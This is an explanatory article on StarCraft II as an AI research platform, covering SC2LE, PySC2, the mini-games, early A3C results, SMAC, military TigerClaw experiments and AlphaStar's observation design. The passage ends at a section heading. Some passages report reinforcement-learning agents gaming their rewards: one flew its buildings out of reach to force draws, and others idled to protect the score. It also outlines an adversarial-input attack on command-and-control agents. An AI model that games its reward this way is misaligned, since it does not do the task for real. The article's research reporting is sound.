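# AlphaStar and the StarCraft II Learning Environment, 2017 to 2019

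## StarCraft II and why it was hard for learning agents

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy video game from Blizzard Entertainment, part of a series that began in 1998. DeepMind, a London AI company that is part of Google, trained a program called AlphaStar to play it. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, and in October 2019 DeepMind reported that a later version had reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the game's official online ladder. Players and researchers have since argued about how fair those games were and how much of AlphaStar's skill came from human examples. AlphaStar grew out of the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), a set of research tools that DeepMind and Blizzard released in August 2017. At that time, standard learning agents could not win a single full game.

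### How a game goes

Teams can play StarCraft II, but tournaments are usually one player against one, and DeepMind chose the same format. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers, or research that improves units. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced SC2LE, summarizes winning as gathering resources, constructing production buildings, raising an army and destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A player with no buildings left loses even if their army survives.

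Money is short at the start of a game, so every purchase rules out another. A worker earns back its price over time, but the player may need to spend that money on a soldier to keep the workers alive.

Before the game, each player picks one of three races. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, describes the races in the original game, and the description applies well enough to StarCraft II. The Protoss, technologically advanced aliens, have strong units that cost a lot and take long to make. The insect-like Zerg have cheap, weak units that come in large numbers, and the human Terrans fall between the two. Professionals usually specialise in one race, which matters when judging a professional who plays another.

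Players divide the game's skills into macro and micro. Macro means running the economy by keeping production going and adding new bases at the right moment. Micro means controlling individual units in a fight, for example by making a ranged unit fire, step back out of reach and fire again. Players do both at once, often in different parts of the map, but the screen shows only one part in detail.

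A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. The rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war. To learn what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting, and that unit may well die.

### What made it hard

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, but StarCraft II players cannot. While a player's own base looks quiet, the opponent may be building a second base or may already have an army halfway across the map. An agent therefore cannot choose a good action from its current view alone. It needs to remember what its scouts saw minutes earlier and estimate what has happened there since.

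StarCraft II has no single best strategy. A player can rush, attacking very early with a few cheap soldiers at the expense of the economy. A player can also expand early, which brings more income later but leaves little to defend it now, or build defences first. Roughly, the rush beats early expansion, defence beats the rush, and early expansion beats defence by building a larger economy. Game designers know this triangle well, and *Designing Strategy*, an essay on the subject, illustrates it with StarCraft's rushes and bunkers.

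Programs also beat one another in cycles. At the 2011 contest of the AIIDE conference, an academic meeting on AI in games, the three best programs played each other 30 times per pairing. Ontañón and colleagues report that Skynet won 26 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 against AIUR, and AIUR won 19 against Skynet, so no ranking of the three can account for all the results. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a similar problem in StarCraft II. One of its two programs favoured a rush with Zerglings, the cheapest Zerg soldiers, and always beat the other, which had no plan against it. Human players lost to the rushing program until they noticed its habit, then beat it consistently. A strong record against a fixed set of opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do once an opponent adapts.

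Another difficulty is the delay between a decision and its effect. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. At the faster of the two speeds that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues describe, the software updates the game 22.4 times a second, so ten minutes of play come to more than 13,000 updates. The choice of buildings in the second minute may decide a battle in the ninth, but the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. Working out which of the thousands of earlier actions led to that result is known as the credit assignment problem. Random trial and error also makes little progress, because advanced units require long chains of buildings that a beginner acting at random almost never completes.

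StarCraft II is also played in real time. The state of the game changes about every 45 milliseconds and both sides act simultaneously, while a chess player may think for minutes. There are also far more options. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, whereas Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues put the choice at each step of SC2LE's point-and-click interface at about 10⁸ possibilities. AlphaStar's actions can address any subset of its units, and DeepMind's announcement of the program, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives an average of about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. For the original StarCraft, Ontañón and colleagues estimate 10¹⁶⁸⁵ states, counting only the possible positions of 400 units on a mid-sized map, compared with about 10⁵⁰ for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Programs for chess and Go look ahead by playing out moves on an internal copy of the board. That method does not transfer directly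 to StarCraft II, because the game has so many options, a hidden opponent and no quick simulator.

Real-time play also favours machines in one respect. A program does not need a mouse, and it can give a separate order to every unit several times a second. Blizzard designed the game around human hands, so a program with that freedom is playing a somewhat different game, and it can win fights with plans that would fail at human speed. This is why much of the debate over AlphaStar is about action rates.

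### The ladder and the speed of human players

Most people who play StarCraft II competitively do so on the ladder, the ranked part of Blizzard's online service Battle.net. Its seven leagues are Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. New players enter a league after five placement matches. According to Blizzard's *Leagues and Ladders FAQ*, only the result of each match and the skill of the players count, not factors such as speed or units destroyed.

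Behind the leagues stands a number, the match-making rating or MMR. It works much like the Elo rating in chess, so a win over a stronger opponent is worth more. Blizzard's model, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the October 2019 paper on AlphaStar, set it out, turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning. For two players whose ratings are well established it comes to

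P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r′) / 568)

where r and r′ are the ratings of the player and the opponent and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 1,000 about 96%. For a sense of the scale, a rating above 3,500 put a player in the top 22% in the 2019 paper's data, while the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch averaged 6,336 over 200 recent matches.

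Unlike the other six leagues, Grandmaster holds at most 200 players in each region and ranks them only by MMR, according to *MMR Distribution*, SC2API's guide to a data tool for the ladder. Under the rules in Blizzard's *Patch 3.4* announcement, members must play at least ten games every three weeks, and the bottom 5% drop to Master each day. Grandmaster is therefore a rank within a region, not a fixed standard of play, and a player near the top can be several hundred MMR points above one near the bottom.

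Actions per minute, or APM, measures a player's speed. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues give a usual human range of 30 to 300, rising roughly with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. APM can overstate how much a player accomplishes. DeepMind noted that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire hot-keys, which register many actions while achieving little. The game therefore also reports effective actions per minute, or EPM, which excludes redundant actions. Even EPM is not enough to compare a human with a program, since a program can place every click precisely.

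### Learning from results, from people and from oneself

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results with a number called the reward. For a full game of StarCraft II, the natural reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives each possible action a probability based on the situation. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that change as it learns.

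A second function, the value function, estimates the expected final result from a given situation. With draws left aside, a value of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. The value function is what lets an agent learn from a single verdict at the end. Suppose the agent attacks in a position with value 0.4 and goes on to win. The result, +1, is 0.6 better than expected, so training makes the attack somewhat more likely in similar positions. Had the agent lost, the result would have been 1.4 worse than expected, and training would have made the attack less likely by a larger step. Researchers call this scheme actor-critic learning, the policy being the actor and the value function the critic. In its simplest form the change to the parameters θ is

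Δθ ∝ (G − V(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the result that followed, V(s) is the value of situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a. The last factor is the direction in which a small change of θ makes that action more likely. The critic moves its estimate towards the results it observes. Because one win is weak evidence about any one attack, the method needs an enormous number of games for the luck to average out.

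Imitation learning trains an agent without a reward, by having it predict what a human did next in situations from recorded games. The agent can learn sensible habits this way without first discovering them by chance, but the training gives it no information about which habits win games.

The standard way to give a learning agent an opponent is self-play, in which the agent plays current copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. DeepMind's chess and Go programs had become very strong this way. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn that in StarCraft, self-play can cycle between strategies, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. For example, when the agent's copies stop rushing, training no longer rewards defending against rushes, so the agent drops that defence and rushing works again.

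### What bots could do before 2017

Bots, the programs that play the game, used few of these methods. Modern competition between them began with the Brood War Application Programming Interface of 2009, which let a program read and control Brood War, the expansion of the first StarCraft. Volunteers had made it by reverse engineering the game, according to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, and the AIIDE contest started a year later. According to Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, most bots had separate components for the economy, strategy and fighting, and most of these were scripted rules that programmers had written after watching experts. Overmind, the winner in 2010, steered its flying units with potential fields, which treat targets as attracting forces and dangers as repelling ones, and UAlbertaBot searched for efficient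 orders in which to construct its buildings. But the overall plan usually came from a script. In 2017 Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues knew of no attempt to learn a full game of this kind end to end by reinforcement learning.

Many bots also had abilities that no human has. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that the most successful ones executed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the entire map at once. The opponents built into StarCraft II are rule-based too. They come in ten levels, and the top three get extra resources or vision.

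None of this was enough against good players. In 2011 the AIIDE winner, Skynet, lost 2–0 to Oriol Vinyals, a former professional who would later be the lead author of both the SC2LE and the AlphaStar papers. Skynet's early attack in the first game nearly succeeded, but the bot then sent its reinforcements in one at a time. In the second game it shot at harmless medics while Vinyals's tanks advanced. A year later Mike "Bakuryu" Lange ran a few Zerglings around inside Skynet's base, and the bot's soldiers and half its workers chased them in vain while Lange built up an economy elsewhere.

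Farooq, Oh and colleagues (2016) report in *StarCraft AI Competition* that ZZZBot, the winner of their 2015 contest, won 81% of its games with a purely scripted rush, launched as early as possible. One of the organisers, a former professional, easily held off the rush, and the bot had no other strategy. They conclude that surprise had worked because the other bots could not adapt. As late as 2017, the professional Song Byung-gu beat four bots in under half an hour, according to Digital Trends' *Artificial intelligence still can't beat pro human players at 'Starcraft'*. These exhibitions had too few games to measure the gap well, but their results agree with each other and with those from the amateur ladder iCCup, where Ontañón and colleagues found that the best bots ranked between D and D+ while the average amateur ranked between C+ and B.

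### From the partnership to the Nature paper

- **4 November 2016.** At Blizzard's convention in California, DeepMind and Blizzard announce that they will open StarCraft II to AI researchers. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, writes that they are "still a long way" from challenging a professional.
- **August 2017.** The two companies release SC2LE.
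- **December 2018.** AlphaStar, playing only Protoss against Protoss, beats TLO 5–0 and then, on 19 December, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score.
- **24 January 2019.** DeepMind makes these matches public, so this AlphaStar is known here as the January version. MaNa wins an exhibition game against a prototype that has to move a camera around the map as people do.
- **Summer 2019.** A new version, trained for all three races and under tighter limits, plays anonymously on Battle.net's European ladder against people who have agreed to take part in the experiment.
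- **30 October 2019.** The journal Nature publishes the paper on this second AlphaStar, the Nature version, with its Grandmaster rating for each race.

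## What SC2LE provided and how the first agents fared on it

SC2LE gave researchers official access to StarCraft II, whereas volunteers had built the interface for the first StarCraft. Blizzard supplied a Linux build of the game, a programming interface and a set of recorded human games. DeepMind supplied PySC2, a Python package that turns the game into an environment for reinforcement learning, along with seven small practice tasks called mini-games.

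### The parts of the release

Learning agents need many copies of a game running at once, usually on rented servers, and StarCraft II had never run on Linux before. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* describes the Linux build as a standalone package for cloud computers that works only through the programming interface. The ordinary Windows and Mac versions contain the same interface, so hobbyists could also write bots at home.

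The programming interface lets a program start a game, read its state, send commands and step through recordings. It gives access in two forms. The feature layers are a stack of image-like grids, viewed through a movable camera. The raw interface is a list of every visible unit with its type, owner, position and health. It has no camera, and a program can address a command to any unit directly, but the fog of war still applies. Vinyals and colleagues wrote in the 2017 paper that using the raw interface counts as "cheating" in comparisons with humans because it gives a program significant extra information, and they trained none of their agents on it. AlphaStar's January version did use it, and people later argued about that.

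PySC2 is built on the interface and runs the game as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward and returns one action. The game waits for each action, so a slow agent is at no disadvantage, whereas a human player must act in real time.

The recordings, called replays, came from ranked one-against-one games on Blizzard's ladder, with the players' names removed. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, reported 65,000 games on the day of release and expected more than half a million within weeks. A replay stores the players' commands, which the game re-runs to reconstruct the match. This makes replays small but ties each one to the version of the game that produced it.

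### What an agent sees

Each feature layer shows one property of the map, such as which player owns the unit at each spot, the height of the ground, or how many hit points a unit has left. An agent therefore does not need to learn to recognise a Marine, the basic Terran foot soldier, from its pixels, because the unit-type layer already holds a code for it.

The minimap layers cover the whole map coarsely, and the screen layers cover the part under the camera in detail. Alghanem and Keerthana (2018), in *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II*, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, count 13 screen layers and 7 minimap layers. Ownership appears in both sets, but unit type and hit points appear only on the screen. To find out what kind of army is approaching, an agent has to move the camera to it, as a person does.

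The layers only approximate what human players see. Players see the map in perspective, with more ground at the back of the picture than at the front, while the layers show it from directly above. An agent therefore sees slightly more than a person at the front and slightly less at the back, and some clicks in human replays have no exact equivalent. To check that this was not a serious handicap, team members played the game from the layers and found that a 64 by 64 grid was enough to pick out and steer single Zerglings.

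Besides the grids, an agent gets numerical data such as its minerals and gas, details of the selected units and what each building is producing. It also gets a list of currently legal actions, which human players see as a panel of buttons that changes with the selection.

### How an agent acts

An action in PySC2 is a function with arguments. Suppose an agent is to send three Marines up a ramp. It first has to select them, which it does by drawing a box:

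[select_rect, [[0], [12, 30], [20, 38]]]

The 0 starts a new selection (a 1 would add to the old one), and the two pairs of numbers are opposite corners of the box on the screen grid. Until something is selected, the move command is missing from the list of legal actions. Now it appears, and the agent can choose it:

[move_screen, [[0], [41, 9]]]

The 0 means that the Marines should move at once instead of finishing earlier orders first, and the pair is the destination. A person would press M, perhaps hold Shift to queue the order, and click. PySC2 combines these steps into a single action.

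In the 2017 experiments, the agents acted once every 8 game updates. At 22.4 updates a second, that is 168 actions a minute, which Vinyals and colleagues round to about 180 and consider reasonable for an intermediate player. Sending the Marines up the ramp takes two actions, or about 0.7 seconds. The next order to the same Marines takes one action, since they remain selected. An agent with the raw interface could have ordered each Marine to a different spot without selecting anything. This is one reason Vinyals and colleagues preferred the point-and-click design, which forces a program to use its limited actions as a person must.

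Vinyals and colleagues count about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. Alghanem and Keerthana count 524 functions in the code, perhaps because it has separate entries for variants of one command. In *pysc2 RLagents*, a set of public notes on the package, a programmer counts every combination of function and arguments on a screen of 84 by 84 cells and gets 101,938,719 possible actions. About 98% of these, or 2 × 84⁴ = 99,574,272, are selection boxes, each defined by two corners on the grid and the choice of whether to add to the current selection. The often-quoted figure of 10⁸ actions therefore mostly counts ways to drag a rectangle, and many of those select exactly the same units, though an untrained agent starts without that information.

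### Rewards and speed

SC2LE offers two rewards for the full game. One is the final result (+1, 0 or −1), and the other is the change in the Blizzard score at each step. Players see this score after a match, but PySC2 makes it available throughout the game. It adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and units and buildings, including unfinished ones.

Mining 50 minerals raises a player's Blizzard score in SC2LE by 50. Spending them on a Marine, which costs 50 minerals, leaves the score unchanged because it counts both unspent minerals and units. Losing the Marine lowers it by 50. The score gives an agent feedback throughout the game and correlates to some extent with winning. But it doesn't reward building an army or attacking, and a player with a large score can still lose.

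A game on a full-sized map, using the 64 by 64 grid, ran at 200 to 700 updates a second on one processor thread, roughly 9 to 31 times as fast as people play. The simplest mini-games ran at up to 2,000 updates a second. Researchers could also run many copies of the game in parallel.

### The seven mini-games

Vinyals and colleagues expected the full game to be out of reach and built the mini-games as intermediate steps. Each has its own small map, a time limit and a reward for one kind of skill.

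- **MoveToBeacon.** One Marine earns a point each time it reaches a marked spot. The best strategy is obvious, and the task mainly checks that an agent works at all.
- **CollectMineralShards.** Two Marines pick up scattered crystals. A good player sends them in different directions.
- **FindAndDefeatZerglings.** Three Marines hunt for Zerglings on a map larger than the screen, so the agent has to move the camera.
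- **DefeatRoaches.** Nine Marines fight four Roaches, a sturdier Zerg unit, for +10 per Roach killed and −1 per Marine lost. After each victory five new Marines and four new Roaches arrive.
- **DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings.** This has the same form, but the enemies include Banelings, which explode among tightly packed soldiers. Each kill is worth 5.
- **CollectMineralsAndGas.** The agent starts with a small base and earns whatever it gathers in the time allowed. To do well it has to build workers and expand.
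- **BuildMarines.** The agent has to produce as many Marines as possible from a small base, which requires workers, then supply depots, then barracks. The map allows only the actions needed for this.

### The first learning agents

All the trained agents in the 2017 paper used A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. It is the actor-critic scheme with many copies of the agent playing at once, here 64, each sending its corrections to one shared network. A3C does not wait for the end of the game to judge an action. It adds up the rewards of the next n steps and lets the value function estimate the rest:

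G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards on those steps, sₙ is the situation n steps later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The experiments used stretches of at most 40 steps, about 14 seconds of play. Later rewards can influence learning only through the value estimate. Another term in the update encourages varied choices, so that the policy does not converge too early on one way of playing.

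Vinyals and colleagues compared three networks. Atari-net, which they adapted from earlier work on Atari games, shrinks the grids into a summary that loses the layout of the map. FullyConv keeps the grids at full resolution, so each cell of the output corresponds to a place where the agent can click. FullyConv LSTM adds a memory to FullyConv so that the network can use earlier observations.

All three chose the function and each of its arguments separately:

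π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) · π(a¹ | s) · … · π(aᴸ | s)

where a⁰ is the function and a¹ to aᴸ are its arguments. This keeps the network small, but the choice of where to click then takes no account of whether the click is an attack or a new building. Vinyals and colleagues also describe the alternative, in which each choice depends on those before it, and they used it later in the paper for imitating people.

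Each network got 100 training runs per task, with randomly drawn settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. Every run lasted 600 million agent steps, or 4.8 billion game updates, which is nearly seven years of continuous play at normal speed. The human scores came from a DeepMind game tester at novice level and a Grandmaster player from Blizzard. The table gives mean scores, with the best result among the three networks in the last column.

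| Mini-game | Random actions | Novice tester | Grandmaster | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| CollectMineralShards | 17 | 133 | 177 | 104 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 4 | 46 | 61 | 49 |
| DefeatRoaches | 1 | 41 | 215 | 101 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 23 | 729 | 727 | 96 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | 12 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 |
| BuildMarines | under 1 | 138 | 133 | 6 |

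The agents did best where a good action earns a reward within seconds. On DefeatRoaches they scored more than twice as much as the novice, though less than half as much as the Grandmaster. They did worst on BuildMarines, where the reward comes only after a series of purchases. The best trained agent made 6 Marines on average, while the best of many untrained networks that Vinyals and colleagues tried made 8. On CollectMineralsAndGas only the best FullyConv run learned to make extra workers and put them to work.

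The last column somewhat overstates the agents' performance, because it shows the best of 100 runs per network. Each human column comes from one person, and the novice beat the Grandmaster on two tasks. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between 6 Marines and 133 is too large for these caveats to explain.

### The full game

For the full game, the agents played Terran against Terran on Abyssal Reef, a map from the ranked ladder, and faced the easiest built-in opponent. A game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a draw. None of the agents learned to win a game.

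The two rewards led to different failures. Among the agents that learned from the final result, the most successful was FullyConv without memory, which avoided constant defeat by moving its buildings out of the attackers' range. Terran players can fly some of their buildings, and a player loses only when all their buildings are gone. The weak opponent often failed to destroy the agent's buildings within the half hour. Without any wins to learn from, the agent could learn only that a draw, scored 0, was better than a loss, scored −1.

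Agents trained on the Blizzard score, which was meant to make learning easier by giving constant feedback, mostly settled on leaving their first workers mining and building nothing. Any clumsy command might have pulled a worker off the minerals and lowered the reward, and random play almost never reached the longer plans that would have raised it.

These experiments used standard 2017 methods and simple networks trained from scratch, so they do not show that reinforcement learning as such could not handle the game. Vinyals and colleagues say that the full game is hard "especially without access to other sources of information such as human replays", and they had also tested learning from replays.

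### Learning from 800,000 replays

Vinyals and colleagues used 800,000 ladder games with all combinations of races for the replay experiments. They did not filter out weak players. The average rating was 3,789, the average speed was 153 actions per minute, and fewer than 1% of the replays came from Master level. Camera movements made up 43% of all actions.

One network learned from these games to predict both who would win and what the player would do next. Its input was a single moment of the game, limited to what that player could see through the fog of war, and it had no memory of earlier moments. Training used 90% of the games, and the test used half a million moments sampled from the rest.

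Predicting the winner was hard. In the first two minutes the network did no better than chance. By the fifteenth minute it was right 65% of the time, and over all moments FullyConv reached 64%. Part of the error was unavoidable, since a player's own view shows little of an army hidden in the fog, and even professional commentators who see the whole map often guess wrong. A value function of this accuracy would give a learning agent only a weak signal.

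The network's first guess at the function for the next action was right about 38% of the time, and the correct function was among its first five guesses about 88% of the time. It was much worse at guessing the exact place. The best version chose the right cell in 10.5% of cases on the screen and 25.9% on the minimap. That version chose the place after choosing the function, and it beat the otherwise identical FullyConv network, which chose them independently, by one percentage point on the screen and 0.2 on the minimap. Atari-net, which loses the map layout, chose the right screen cell in 1.2% of cases. The only baseline for these figures is a network with random weights, which guessed the function correctly 4.3% of the time. This baseline is weak because one action, moving the camera, is so common.

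Vinyals and colleagues also let the imitating network play the full game. It built army units, and built more of them the longer it had trained. It did better at this than every reinforcement learning agent did on BuildMarines, even though that map allowed only the necessary actions and the imitating network had to handle the whole game. It was still a long way from good play, but it had got past the long chain of steps before the first soldier, where agents learning by trial and error got stuck. Vinyals and colleagues proposed starting from an imitating network and then improving it by reinforcement learning on wins and losses.

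### The mini-games after 2017

Other researchers took up the mini-games quickly, often with far less computing power. Alghanem and Keerthana ran A3C with between 4 and 16 parallel agents. Their agent learned MoveToBeacon well, but on CollectMineralShards it kept its two Marines together instead of splitting them up. It learned CollectMineralShards much faster and scored better when it started from a network trained on DefeatRoaches, presumably because both tasks consist of selecting units and moving them within one screen. On BuildMarines their agent scored zero. It had only learned to send a few workers to the minerals when the researchers ran out of storage and had to stop, after about 4,000 games.

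A team at DeepMind had closed most of the gap to the Grandmaster by June 2018. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent plays better if its network compares objects directly, wherever they are on the map. Their network first condenses the screen and minimap into a grid of 8 by 8 cells. For each cell i it then computes three lists of numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and combines them as follows:

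wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The product of query and key measures how relevant cell j is to cell i, d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The new description aᵢ of cell i is a mixture of information from all the cells, with the most relevant ones weighted most heavily. The description of a cell with a Marine can therefore include information directly from a cell with a distant enemy. The operation is called self-attention, and language models use it too.

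This agent outscored the Grandmaster on four of the seven tasks: 303 to 215 on DefeatRoaches, 196 to 177 on CollectMineralShards, 736 to 727 on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, and 62 to 61 on FindAndDefeatZerglings. The last two margins are too small to mean much when the comparison is with a single person. On BuildMarines it made 123 Marines, compared with 6 for the 2017 agents and 133 for the Grandmaster. It was still well behind the Grandmaster on CollectMineralsAndGas, with 4,906 to 7,566.

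Self-attention accounts for little of this jump, however. Zambaldi and colleagues also trained a control agent with ordinary convolution layers in its place, and it made 120 Marines and scored 295 on DefeatRoaches. In their table the control agent is ahead on CollectMineralsAndGas, with 5,055, although they write that the relational agent was equal or better on every task. The relational agent's largest lead was on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings, where the control scored 602. They attribute the improvement over 2017 to several factors, including a better learning algorithm, more careful tuning and longer training. Their agents trained for 10 billion steps, about 17 times as many as in 2017. The self-attention module made a clearer difference in a puzzle about keys and boxes, where agents with it solved over 98% of the levels and agents without it solved fewer than 75%.

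The agents trained on CollectMineralShards with two Marines were also tested with five. Some runs of the relational agent did better than the control, but the results varied widely and the advantage shrank with larger networks. A high score on a mini-game is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will handle even a small change to it.

BuildMarines still appealed to researchers without DeepMind's budget because it contains a little of the full game's economy. *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019) still called it an open challenge for standard methods, and it cut the list of actions further and guided the agent with commands in plain English. *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined a learned network with a search through possible build orders, and chose BuildMarines because training on it took a reasonable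 amount of time and computing power. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (2020), people picked the intermediate goals for an agent to learn one after another. All three put in by hand some of the knowledge that the 2017 agents had failed to discover.

### Teams of agents and simulated battles

SC2LE is designed for one agent to command everything. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark for cooperation in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), because they saw no standard test of it comparable to the Atari games. In SMAC, each soldier is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings, and the soldiers have to win a fight together, with no economy or base.

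SMAC has 14 scenarios, which *SMACv2* (2022) sorts into three types. In some, both sides have the same units, and in others the enemy has extra ones. The rest require a particular trick. In one, three Stalkers, a ranged Protoss unit, have to alternate between retreating and firing against five Zealots, which fight only at close range. In another, six Zealots can beat 24 Zerglings only by blocking a narrow corridor so that the Zerglings cannot surround them. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the largest team as 27 agents. That paper's method, QMIX, trains the team by combining each soldier's estimate of the value of its own actions into one estimate for the team. The team estimate never falls when an individual estimate rises, so if each soldier picks the action it rates highest, the team estimate is also at its highest.

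SMAC became a widely used benchmark in its field, but it inherited some of StarCraft II's inconveniences. Results from different versions of the game are not always comparable, according to WhiRL's *SMAC* page, and the original paper used version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10. *SMAClite* (2023) also objects that anyone who wants a new scenario must learn Blizzard's map editor for a single benchmark, and it rebuilds a very similar challenge without StarCraft II.

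Researchers at the United States Army Research Laboratory also used the map editor to recreate a training exercise called TigerClaw, in which a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed and defeat a Red force on the other side. They gave the game's units military symbols and adjusted their speed, range and damage to resemble real vehicles. The agent can only order each group of units to attack one of nine areas of the map or do nothing.

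Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, compared two ways of training such an agent with A3C. The first starts every practice battle from the beginning. The second replays most of one battle that a person had fought and hands over to the agent near the end. Each time the agent scores about as well as the person from that point, the handover moves earlier, until the agent fights the whole battle. With a picture of the battlefield as input, agents trained the first way lost 13.57 Blue units on average and those trained the second way lost 2.94, close to the person's 2.80.

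Waytowich and colleagues conclude that the agent matches the human expert. It did so on its own losses, but it destroyed only 13.17 Red units against the expert's 17. The method also depended on image input. When the agent received the same battle as a list of numbers, without terrain, backward training hardly reduced its losses (10.66 against 11.22). The agent trained only against one scripted opponent.

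A follow-up shows how easily such an agent fails when someone interferes with its input. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, trained agents on TigerClaw and on a second map, modelled on the Army's National Training Center, where Blue has to defend. They then altered the observations slightly before the agent received them. The standard recipe they used changes each input number by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction most disturbs the network's output:

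x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original observation, ε the size of the change and L a measure of the network's error. Even small changes caused serious drops in performance, and fully trained agents seemed more vulnerable than partly trained ones. The attack relies on the strong assumption that the enemy has a complete copy of the network. Dabholkar and colleagues argue that the results are a reason to develop sturdier training methods before anyone relies on such agents in the field.

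### Upkeep

Later versions of PySC2 removed some of the simplifications in the 2017 release. According to DeepMind's release notes, version 2.0 added ordinary pixel images and let two agents play each other, which self-play requires. Version 3.0 added the raw interface for agents, and version 4.0 added the code AlphaStar used to convert game data into a form suitable for neural networks.

Development of PySC2 has since stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded the last change to the code on 23 July 2024. In June 2026 OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for research papers, still listed that date and rated the project's maintenance as stale. The number of users who had bookmarked PySC2 on GitHub still rose from 8,162 in August 2025 to 8,295. The current release is still 4.0.0, and DeepMind's *PySC2* download page offers builds for specific Python versions only up to 3.10.

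The parts from Blizzard have aged more. The Ecosyste.ms copy of Blizzard's instructions lists Linux builds only up to version 4.10 of the game, ladder maps up to the third season of 2019, and replay packs only for version 3.16.1. According to DeepMind's *PySC2* documentation, a replay works only in the version of the game it was recorded in, so researchers who want recent human games have to collect them and match them to the right build. The platform still works with old versions of the game, and volunteers have taken over small repairs. One publishes *py-s2client-proto*, a package that keeps Blizzard's communication files usable with current Python software.

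## How AlphaStar reads the game and chooses an action

The agents of 2017 received StarCraft II as feature layers and selected units by dragging a box over them. AlphaStar instead received a list of units and gave orders directly to units on the list. Vinyals and colleagues had called this raw interface "cheating" for comparisons with humans. For the Nature version, the team kept the raw interface but added a camera restriction, which hides some details of enemy units until the agent moves its camera to them.

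In the Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues write AlphaStar's policy as

π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and sₜ is everything the agent has observed and done since the game began. The strategy statistic z summarises one human game whose strategy the agent can follow. A single neural network computes the policy. The team trained three networks of the same design, one for each race.

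### What the network receives

At each step the network receives a list, a map and a set of single numbers.

The list holds up to 512 entities, including both players' units and buildings and neutral objects such as mineral fields. It gives each entity's type, owner, position, health, shields and energy. It also gives each unit's orders, the time until its weapon can fire again, how much of a building's construction is complete, and how many workers are gathering at a base. If the agent has seen an enemy building that the fog of war now covers, the building stays on the list, marked as a snapshot.

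The map is a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Its layers show ground height, which areas the player can currently see, where units can walk, where buildings can stand, who owns the entities in each place and where units are under attack. Another layer shows creep, the living ground cover that spreads around Zerg buildings.

The scalar data, or single numbers, include the player's resources, army size, workforce size, idle worker count and completed upgrades, as well as both players' races, the game time and the camera position. The network also receives the strategy statistic z with these data.

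The camera covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 in the game's distance units. For an enemy unit outside it, the agent's list of units gives only the owner, the position and whether the entry is a snapshot, which is roughly what a person learns from a coloured dot on the minimap. When one of AlphaStar's scouts meets an army on the far side of the map, the agent receives the number and location of the enemy units, but it must use an action to move the camera there to learn whether they are Zealots or stronger units. Cloaked enemy units appear on the list only when they are inside the camera's rectangle.

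The camera restriction is looser for the agent's own units. AlphaStar can select them anywhere on the map, and it needs the camera only for certain orders, such as placing a building. The list also includes information that human players must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy and the units hidden behind others on the screen.

### From the list and the map to one summary

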